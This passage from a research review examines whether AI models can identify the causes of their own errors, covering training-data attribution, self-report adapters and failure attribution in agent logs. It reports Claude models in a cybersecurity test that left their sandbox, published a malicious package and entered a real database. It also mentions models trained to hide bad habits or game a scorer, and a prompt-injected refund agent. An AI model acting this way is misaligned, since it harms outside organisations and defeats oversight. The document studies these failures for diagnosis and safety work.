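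A more basic difficulty is that most errors probably involve nothing unusual inside the model. When the Llama model read 9.11, its neurons for Bible verses were responding as usual, and a "known entity" signal that responds to a familiar name is working as training shaped it. Injected patterns are much easier to notice than the ordinary processing behind a typical wrong answer, because experimenters choose patterns that are strong and out of place. Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to discovering that somebody has tampered with a model than to explaining why it gets decimals wrong.

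None of these injection experiments tested whether a model can explain a natural error. An investigator could test this by collecting real mistakes, using patching to find which computation produced each one, and asking the model to choose the cause from a list that included plausible wrong ones. A second model, given only the transcript, would choose from the same list. Researchers have begun training models to describe their own computations, which may make such a test easier to pass, but investigators would still need the comparison with the second model to show privileged access.

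## Does a model know which training caused its error?

Suppressing neurons associated with Bible verses can show why a model called 9.11 larger than 9.8, but not how those neurons came to affect how it compares decimals. That happened in training, when a program gave the model some text, measured how badly the model predicted it, and adjusted the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeated this many thousands of times, changing the same weights each time, and nothing in the model records which text led to which change.

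A model can't look up what in its training caused an error, and can only infer an answer from what it now knows and does. Models get even simple facts about their training wrong. The Allen Institute for AI's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research showing that the cutoff date a model gives for its training data often doesn't match what it knows.

Tracing an error to the training that caused it is hard even for developers, who have the training records. ChatGPT's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward signal meant for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The signal happened to favour metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop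 in training spread the habit to other modes. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too. This was an unwanted habit rather than a wrong answer, but both are hard to diagnose for the same reason. ChatGPT could have noticed the goblins in its own replies, but it had no record of the rewards that encouraged them.

### Training the model again

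The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the error goes away. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes this test on small models trained on books. For each of four passages a model had generated, the researchers ranked the training examples by estimated influence and deleted the top 20, 50 or 100. They then trained a new model from scratch and measured how likely it was to produce the same passage.

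Retraining a model once without the suspect data proves little. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so training twice on the same data can give different models, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out. An investigator can train several models with the suspect data and several without, then compare their error rates. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead keeps the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed, so that only deleting the data can make a difference. This comes closer to explaining why this particular model went wrong, which is what a user wants to know.

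Redundant causes are also common in training data. If thousands of web pages give the 2024 revenue figure, deleting any one changes nothing, although together they may have caused the error. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a model trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, deleting one example also changes the answers it would later have produced and learned from. The feedback loop behind the goblins is an example.

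### Estimating the effect instead

Since retraining for every error costs too much, researchers estimate its result by training-data attribution. The classic tool is the influence function. For a training example z and a wrong answer y, Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give it as

influence of z on y = g_yᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

- g_z is the gradient for the training example. It has one number for each weight in the model, showing how fast the model's prediction of z gets worse as that weight increases.
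- g_y is the same list for the wrong answer.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the model's total error on its training data curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less importance to weights that the rest of the data hold firmly in place.
- The superscript ᵀ means that the lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up, which gives a single score.

A positive score means that giving z more weight in training would make the wrong answer more likely. For example, a model might have only two weights, with g_y equal to (2, 1) and a curvature of 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. A training example with gradient (2, 0) then scores 2 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1, while one with gradient (0, 2) scores 1 × 2 ÷ 1 = 2. The second example has more effect on the wrong answer, even though that answer is more sensitive to the first weight, because the other training data constrain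 the second weight less.

For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so practical methods compress the gradients and approximate H. The effect of one training example is also faint. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which tries to trace harmful and false outputs to their sources, notes that this effect is spread thinly over a very large number of weights.

Researchers check these estimates by deleting random parts of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted changes with the actual ones. The usual score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the method ranked the deletions by effect in exactly the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance.

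*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) studied small models learning arithmetic from scratch. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones.

| Study | Training whose effect was estimated | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small, random subsets deleted | 0.34 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small, single examples deleted | 0.40 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, 1% of examples deleted | 0.97 |
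| Lee and colleagues | 100 steps of training, 152-million-weight model | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | All 30,518 steps, 86-million-weight model | 0.17 and 0.22 |

The high scores come from a method that avoids the usual approximations by working backwards through every step of training. For each output investigated, it takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself, and its accuracy falls as more data are deleted. It works well on fine-tuning (a short round of further training on a finished model) and on short stretches of longer training. It did no better than chance over a full run from scratch in Lee and colleagues' experiment. All these tests measured how well models predicted text, and none was specifically about mistakes.

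The evidence is even weaker for models as large as the ones people use. Li and colleagues applied their less computationally demanding method to a model with 70 billion weights, but the retraining needed to check it would have taken too much computation. Instead, they trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured whether the output became more likely. This test measures how an example would affect the finished model, which may differ from how it affected the model during training.

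Lee and colleagues also found a limit on how specific a correct diagnosis can be. When they repeated the training with a different random seed, the ranking of individual blocks of text was almost unrelated to the first ranking (correlations from −0.01 to 0.09), but the same kinds of data stood out each time. After the worked examples of arithmetic were deleted, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. It solved 126 after plain sums such as "88 * 2 = 176" were deleted. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which partly explains their importance. Even so, researchers can test a claim like "I learned this from worked examples" and expect it to hold when training is repeated, while a claim about one document might not.

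### Matching the words

A much faster approach is to search the training data for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for Ai2's open models, whose full training data are public. In about four and a half seconds, it finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows the user up to ten source documents for each.

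A match shows only that the response and a training document share text. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the response, and Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause". The model might have written the same sentence without that document, and it can also learn from a document without copying its words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code is enough to hide its source, because the match breaks up into short fragments that many documents share.

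Matching a model's output to its training data can still suggest what to test. One of Ai2's models, with 13 billion weights, wrongly said that its knowledge ended in August 2023. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* reports that Ai2 traced this claim to the model's post-training data, the examples that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and used the finding to improve a larger model. If the trace is right, the model made a false statement about its training because that statement was in its training data. Confirming this would require retraining the smaller model without those examples.

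### Knowing the habit without knowing its source

Models can report some effects of their training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing the behaviour. Lindsey recounts that a model trained to make risky choices called itself "risk-seeking" when asked how it chose between lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that another model, trained on code with security holes, could state that its code was insecure. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness. It could help with diagnosis, since a model that can report that it writes insecure code can warn the user before anyone finds the hole.

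The ability weakens when the behaviour appears only after a particular trigger in the prompt, as *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Many self-descriptions would also fit almost any model, so *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests models on a quirk that differs between them, which is how much more often each one admits to a behaviour when admitting it means answering "yes" rather than "no". A model can't predict its own figure from knowing how models behave in general.

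An accurate description of a habit doesn't identify the training that caused it. A model might take risks because developers trained it on examples of risky choices, or because a reward signal happened to favour them. "I am risk-seeking" is true in both cases, but the developer would have to fix the examples in one and the reward signal in the other. A model that writes insecure code can guess that it learned to do so from insecure examples, and it will often be right, but so would anyone else who knew about the habit and made the same guess.

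### Describing a change in the weights

Some researchers have trained models to report what fine-tuning changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 variants of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only when given a secret code. One variant compared language models to basketball stars when the prompt began with the right digits, and otherwise answered normally. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the variants, to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

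With the adapter, the answers of one model, Qwen3-4B, scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic on 100 variants that the adapter had never seen, compared with 1.21 without it. In a second test, each variant had learned from 100 news stories about a single event. A separate adapter reproduced the headline behind the stories with a score of 4.22, although the stories never included it. So the changed weights contain information about the training data that a model can learn to put into words.

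The skill was narrow. The adapter for topics scored 1.25 on headlines, about as badly as no adapter. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters failed on all 100 variants of each of the five models tested. A developer would need to know such a trigger to predict when an error will recur.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) broadened the training to hundreds of variants with many kinds of behaviour, including some that amount to mistakes, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, a collection of models trained to hide a bad habit. The makers of AuditBench instilled these habits through sample conversations or invented documents. An answer counted as correct if it named the habit, so the score doesn't measure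 whether a model could tell which kind of training it had received.

The adapter missed the deeper cause when a habit had one. One model had learned 52 habits, all of them ways to get higher scores from a flawed scoring system. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but its reports never mentioned the aim of scoring well. The adapter also led the original model to report habits it did not have, which often came from the adapter's own training examples.

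These studies can't fully tell whether a model knows what it was trained on or only knows how it tends to behave. A variant trained on basketball talks about basketball, so "basketball" correctly answers both "What were you trained on?" and "What do you tend to bring up?"

### A cause that nobody could find by reading

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a habit from training data that has no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. The data contained no references to cats, but the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and made cat puns.

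The effect may not be general. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

Even if the effect occurs only with LoRA, a developer who read or searched all of the student's training data would find nothing about cats. The developer could find the cause by training another student on numbers from an ordinary teacher. If that student shows no special liking for cats, the first teacher's numbers were responsible. The original student might correctly report that it likes cats, but an explanation based on what its training data plausibly contained would wrongly point to texts about cats.

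### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares a model's claims about which training caused an error with the results of attribution or retraining. In the closest work, Zhou and colleagues checked models' claims about what in the prompt had influenced them, and Goel and colleagues checked claims about training but not about errors. Developers have traced some faults to training without reporting whether the model had identified the cause.

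The experiment is practical with small models and fine-tuning. Researchers could mix ten kinds of document into the training data, train three models on everything, and train three more for each kind, with that kind left out, for a total of 33 runs. Comparing the models would show which kinds of document caused which errors. The researchers would then ask the models trained on everything whether each kind had contributed to each error, and score the answers by balanced accuracy. Another model, given only the errors and the list of documents, would answer the same questions, to show how accurately a model can answer them from general knowledge.

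A sharper version would use pairs of models that make the same error for different reasons. Suppose both say that the dose of an invented drug is 50 mg, when the correct dose is 15 mg. One learned this from false leaflets, and the other from sample conversations in which an assistant gave the wrong dose. The researchers would confirm by retraining that each source was responsible, then ask each model which source it had learned from. An outsider who saw only the wrong answer would be right half the time. If 65 of 100 such models chose correctly, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because guessing would produce a score that high in only about two of every thousand experiments. The outsider should also be allowed to question each model at length, because a model trained on leaflets may write like a leaflet, which could reveal the source to anyone.

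## Can an agent find the step that made a long task fail?

An agent's work on a task leaves a record, called its trajectory, whereas a model has no record of its training to consult. If one step caused the failure, a model can look for it in the trajectory. Choosing the right step is hard because an early mistake usually reappears in every later step that builds on it.

Researchers look for the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer* and counted the film below it, *Wonder Woman 1984*, as part of the top ten. At step 19, the team answered five, but the correct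 answer was six. Step 16 is the decisive step because the table from step 12 was correct and step 19 only passed on a count that was already wrong.

In nearly every benchmark for this task, a model reads another system's trajectory, so the scores measure how well it diagnoses failures as an outsider. They are still relevant to self-diagnosis, since an agent asked about its own run has little evidence beyond the same transcript, but they can't show whether the agent has privileged access to the causes of its own mistakes. Only a few studies have had agents examine their own runs.

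### Reading the log

Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution, appeared in 2025. It contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles work together. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested several on the benchmark's two parts, whose runs average 9 and 29 steps. GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52% of the short runs and 36% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 found it in 51% and 36%, although it named the right agent in 82% of the long runs. The scores for the long runs are all consistent with a sample of 28 runs, so a difference of a few points between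 two models means little.

Accuracy also depends on how the model searches for the step. Deng and colleagues gave three recent models the whole log and asked for the decisive step. The models named the exact step in only 15% to 18% of the Who&When failures, but they came within three steps of it in 61% to 73%. In the DeFA method, the model first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps. It then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing one. This raised GLM-5.2's exact accuracy from 17.9% to 52.7%. Knowing how the error spread contributed to this gain, since accuracy fell to 40.2% when the researchers removed the traced connections from the final decision but kept the same candidate steps and their text.

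The decisive step is still hard to find in long runs. DeFA found it in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures that averaged 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 more steps followed the decisive one. In one, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly lodging prices as the price of a two-night stay. Later checks corrected a separate arithmetic mistake in the budget but not the lodging total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the decisive step in 7.6% of the benchmark's runs when it read the whole log at once, and in 24.1% with the paper's own method, the best of the six compared.

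### Errors planted in successful runs

*Who&When Pro* (2026) deliberately created failures instead of collecting them. It replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, made the agent commit an error there, and let the agent continue. *Who&When Pro* kept only the runs in which this changed the outcome from success to failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). This produced 12,326 failures involving text, images and video.

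Planting an error in a successful run gives much cleaner labels than asking people to read logs, because the researchers know where the error is and have seen the run succeed without it. Some labels can still be wrong, because the agent redoes every step after the planted error and will occasionally fail for some other reason.

Models score far higher on these failures than on those in Who&When, as Deng and colleagues' results on text runs show.

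| Model and method | Exact step, Who&When | Exact step, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole log | 14.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, whole log | 15.8% | 71.7% |
| GLM-5.2, whole log | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| GLM-5.2, DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

Much of the gap has to do with the length of the runs. Runs in Who&When Pro average 7.5 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, so there are fewer steps to choose from. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RecordRoute* that picking a step at random is right for 29% of the text failures in Who&When Pro, and that always picking the last step is right for 49%. Those baselines make a score of 70% less impressive.

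Duan and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to choose the kind of error from the benchmark's list. On 128 failures, it named the right step 67% of the time but the right kind of error only 27% of the time. It got the agent, the step and the kind of error all right in 20% of cases.

Planted errors can also leave clues to their location. In one system in Who&When Pro, an agent does household tasks in a text game. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in 310 of this system's 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the planted error, because the resumed part of the run contains none. A program that picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the steps say. In another system, the reasoning normally continues to the end, but a simple word-counting classifier that looked at one step at a time still found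 95% of the errors.

Some of these errors shouldn't be visible from a single step. In one run of a household task, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step noted that the book wasn't there. A person would have to compare the two steps to see the mistake, but the classifier detected it from the wording of the later step alone.

Models that haven't trained on the benchmark seem to make little use of where the reasoning stops. GPT-4.1 found 59% of the household errors, and its accuracy fell by 4 points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error. Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 9. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100% on the original runs but lost between 31 and 99 points when the reasoning continued past the error. They had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which wouldn't help diagnose a real failure.

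Duan and colleagues' own program, which ranks steps by the words and letter sequences they contain, shows a similar drop. It found 90.9% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro, and 86.8% after the researchers masked the words that carried the content. When retrained and tested on 218 natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant, it found 27.1%. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that read the logs, did slightly worse, at 23.9%.

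Natural errors aren't necessarily harder to find than planted ones for a model that reads the whole run. In AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes both types, GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones, while Xu and Gao's word classifier found 66% and 20%. The two types came from different kinds of task, which may partly explain these results. Models that haven't trained on the labels probably score low on Who&When more because the runs are long and the labels debatable than because natural errors are subtler.

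### Running the rest again

Some researchers edit the step they suspect and rerun the task from there, because reading the log can't establish that the agent would have succeeded without the mistake.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, do this for each step of a failed run:

1. A language model proposes three small corrections to the step.
2. The system puts in one correction at a time, leaves everything earlier unchanged, and works through the later steps again.
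3. If at least one of the three corrected runs succeeds, the step counts as a cause.
4. Where several corrections work, the system keeps the one that changes the least text.

They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in this way. However, they could execute the corrected runs only for programming tasks. For school maths, web research and medical questions, another model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Those predictions account for 354 of the 555 repairs.

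On the programming tasks, CausalFlow fixed 41% of the failed programs. A simpler method, in which the model criticises its whole answer and rewrites it, fixed 80%, but it changed more of the text and didn't identify which step had been wrong.

Counting a step as a cause when at least one of three corrected attempts succeeds works if a program can repeat the later steps exactly, but it is too lenient for an agent that behaves partly at random. If an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts from a given step without any correction, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. About half of such steps would count as causes even if the corrections did nothing.

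*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead compares how often runs end well. In its example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. In a process called resampling, the system returns to a chosen step many times, and each time the same agent decides again and continues to the end, without being given a corrected step. The share of runs that end well shows whether the outcome was still undecided at that step.

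Suppose an investigator does this 50 times from each step, with the following results.

| Agent decides again from | Runs without a refund | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, looking up the order | 20 of 50 | 28% to 54% |
| Step 2, deciding on a refund | 19 of 50 | 26% to 52% |
| Step 3, calling the refund tool | 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% |
| Step 4, writing the confirmation | 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% |

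Looking up the order at step 1 did no harm, but going back to step 1 prevents the refund about as often as going back to step 2, because every run from step 1 also makes the decision at step 2 again. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which a new attempt still changes the outcome, which here is step 2. The agent issued the refund at step 3, but had already committed to doing so by then.

This finds the step but doesn't explain why the agent decided as it did. To find out why, the investigator can return to step 2 and change what the agent sees. If deleting the hidden instruction reduces the refund rate from 62% to 2%, the instruction caused nearly all of the refunds. If the agent says instead that it misread the refund policy, the investigator can test that by making the policy clearer and leaving the instruction in place.

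Sometimes a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose an agent pays the wrong amount only if it both misreads an invoice and skips a check, and that it makes each mistake 30% of the time when that step is resampled. With both mistakes held in place, it always fails. Resampling either step alone lowers the failure rate to 30%, so each mistake seems responsible for 70 percentage points, a total of 140. But resampling both steps lowers the rate to 9%, so there are only 91 points to explain.

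Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. Holding the misreading in place raises the chance of failure by 21 points when the check is free to vary (from 9% to 30%) and by 70 points when the agent has skipped it (from 30% to 100%). The average is 45.5 points, and the skipped check gets the same share, for a total of 91. On an artificial case with this structure, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third step that played no part.

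Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes. The method also needs simulated tools, because replaying the task with the real refund tool would pay the customer again on every run. It takes many runs too, since the refund example used 200 for four steps.

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues did the replays in advance to reduce the computation needed for each diagnosis. They labeled a large set of failures by replaying runs and planting errors, then trained a small model to predict the decisive step from the log. On Who&When, it beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. Its feedback also improved the performance of other agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. The feedback was therefore useful, though an agent may do better after a second look even when the diagnosis is wrong.

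### When a replay doesn't match the original

Replay depends on the investigator restoring everything as it was. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored each one, and continued the run with a fixed program so that no language model could introduce differences. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

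Computers take random numbers in order from a long sequence. The snapshot didn't include the position in that sequence, so after a restoration the tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Five restored copies of the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was exact. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, all 24 restored runs matched the original.

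A review of existing replay methods, including CausalFlow, Causal Agent Replay and the one behind Who&When Pro, found that none reports how often its replays match the original run. This matters more when a claim rests on a single replay. If someone changes one step, re-runs the task once and sees it succeed, the reason may be that a tool happened to work the second time, rather than the correction. Comparing success rates over many runs is safer, because the tools only have to fail as often as before, not at the same moments. This may also be the only option with the leading models, since companies run them on shared hardware that can give different outputs for the same input even with the randomness setting at zero.

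The divergences in this experiment never changed the final grade, so a check of only success or failure would have missed them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such divergences change what a language model does next.

### Disputed steps

Even experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of annotators on the same long failures, the two chose the same step in 40.3% of cases. In 38.1%, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts reviewed the disagreements and removed the cases they couldn't resolve, so the final labels are better than the initial ones. Still, the best method's score of 24.1% looks less poor when compared with the annotators' 40.3% agreement rather than with a perfect score.

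*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may be a mistake to look for a single step to blame. Three experts independently marked every step that contributed to a failure, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might blame the step where the agents started writing code without first searching the web, while another might accept that choice and blame a later step. Models sampled several times found many of the steps the experts marked and gave similar reasons. The paper concludes that models scored poorly on earlier benchmarks because only one answer was allowed, not because they lacked ability.

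That explains some of the low scores, but a model can agree with experts without finding the cause. If three experts blame three different steps, an investigator can correct each one separately and re-run the task. If only one correction helps, the other two experts were wrong, even if their arguments were reasonable. A model that offers several candidate steps gives the investigator a useful list to test.

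Other disagreements are about definitions, so more re-runs would not settle them. In the trip-planning failure, correcting the lodging price when the agent first recorded it would fix that error, and so would catching it in a later check. Under the usual definition, the decisive step is the recording step, because it came first. Under Shah's rule, it could be the later check, if a new attempt at the check would sometimes catch the mistake. TraceElephant defines it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. An agent that answers "I should have caught it when I checked the total" could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another.

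### Blaming the task

Sometimes none of the agent's steps caused the failure. A coding agent can fail because the instructions are ambiguous, the test environment is broken, or a test gives different results from one run to the next. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang built AutoTriage, a system to separate these failures from the agent's own. They measured its agreement with people using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If two judges agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

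Two people who judged the same failures agreed with a kappa of 0.929. AutoTriage reached 0.833 when its judge, GPT-5.2 Codex, could run code and tests. Hu and colleagues tested three models with the text alone, with the text and files, and with a full environment where they could run code. Being able to run code helped some models more than others.

The weaker judges tended to blame the task for failures that were the agent's fault, and to build plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the cause. These models were judging other agents' work, so self-interest can't explain the error. A weak model may find it easier to think of a possible flaw in the instructions than to find the bug. But an agent with this habit would also excuse its own failures, and a developer who believed it would rewrite sound tests and leave the agent's mistakes unfixed.

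### What the activations contain

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model that names the wrong step has information about the right one. They recorded the activations of seven small open-weight models as the models read each step of a log. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those activations whether experts had marked the step as decisive. The probe's answer was the step with the highest score.

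| Model, on the short Who&When runs | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14% | 48% | 30% |
| Llama 3B | 22% | 46% | 35% |
| Gemma 4B | 11% | 44% | 22% |

The last column shows the results of trying to get the information into the model's answer. Attention heads are parts of a network that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Using labelled examples, the researchers found some heads that tended to focus on the decisive step and others that strongly influenced the step number the model wrote. On new logs, they used a vote among the first group to choose a step, then adjusted the second group's output towards it. All seven models were more accurate with this method than with any of the prompts, on both short and long runs.

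Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the failing step but don't say it. Their results are compatible with that, but the probes had an advantage over the prompted models because they were trained on labelled failures. Duan and colleagues also trained a program on labelled failures, using only words and letter sequences. It found the decisive step in 37% of 126 Who&When failures, which appear to be the same collection of short runs that Zheng and colleagues used. The probes for the seven models scored between 37% and 48%. Much of what the probes detected could therefore be typical wording or position, which a model's activations contain whether or not the model has understood the mistake. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, but Zheng and colleagues also used labels to choose the heads.

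### Agents that examine their own runs

An agent that is good at finding errors in other systems' logs may not be as good at finding its own, because models often overlook errors in their own turns that they would catch in a user's message. Two studies from 2026 had agents judge themselves.

In *POIROT* (2026), each agent in a team assesses its own trajectory and the other agents' behaviour, and the system combines these assessments to decide where the failure began. The paper uses 121 of the Who&When failures. The accuracy of the combined verdict can't show how well any agent judged itself, because the team could reach the right answer even if one agent always blamed another.

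In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing self-diagnosis. They first trained small Qwen models on diagnoses written by GPT-5.6 Sol, then on tasks that included ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. After each run, the model was told whether it had succeeded and then listed its own errors, giving the type, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program checked each entry against the record of the run. The training method penalised the steps with confirmed errors, and the penalties were larger for types of error that more often accompanied failure.

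To check whether the penalties fell on the right steps, the researchers had another language model mark the decisive step in each failed run without seeing the penalties. They then ranked each run's steps by penalty and scored the run 1 if the marked step came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score was 0.494, about what a ranking would get if it always put the marked step second. A random ranking averaged 0.266, and a method that assigns credit by comparing similar situations across runs averaged 0.303.

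So the models' diagnoses of their own runs helped predict where another reader would place the error. But that reader was also a language model working from the transcript, and if both misread a run in the same way, their shared mistake counts as a success. The quotations don't show that a diagnosis was correct either, only that the agent wrote those words at that step. Because ALFWorld is a simulation, a stronger check would be fairly easy. Researchers could have the agent decide again many times from the step it blamed, do the same from a step it didn't blame, and compare the results.

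## What happened when developers checked models' accounts of real incidents?

In July 2026, Anthropic had to explain why three Claude models had attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

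Anthropic's first report described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought, so Anthropic concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that conclusion and instead attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what the model had said.

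In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. At action 81 of nearly 1,900, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's registration process "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

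Mythos 5 wrote this reason during the attack, so it looks like better evidence than an explanation reconstructed afterwards. Researchers can still test it, because if the reason is accurate, clearer signs that the internet is real should make the model less likely to attack.

### Adding signs that the internet was real

Anthropic tested the prediction by resampling the transcript from action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. The researchers added details to the preceding output, such as real or fake certificate information, and let the model continue for five turns.

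With the realistic details, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs from action 67, up from about 11%. Its actions hardly changed. It acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs from action 67, whichever details it saw, and in 74% to 89% of runs from action 58. In one run, it wrote that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

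These results count against the stated reason but don't refute it, because a model's output can acknowledge that a target may be real even when the model rates that as unlikely. The researchers therefore tried a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

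So Mythos 5's belief about its target probably did matter, and the July explanation was incomplete rather than simply false. It left out why so much evidence had failed to convince the model, and why a serious chance of harming real people wasn't enough to stop it. Even the role of belief is somewhat uncertain. A line saying that a host is not part of the exercise also works as a warning to leave it alone, so the experiment can't show whether the model changed its mind or obeyed the warning.

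Another experiment suggests a cause missing from the stated reason. The researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied the number of turns between the model reading that message and reaching a harmful action.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

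Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already started, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. An instruction might also have less effect when it is further back in the text. Putting the same amount of unrelated text between the reminder and the action would show how much of the weakening comes from the model's own activity.

### What fresh copies made of the same evidence

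Anthropic also showed each tool output from the incident to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only three outputs, about 1%, that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

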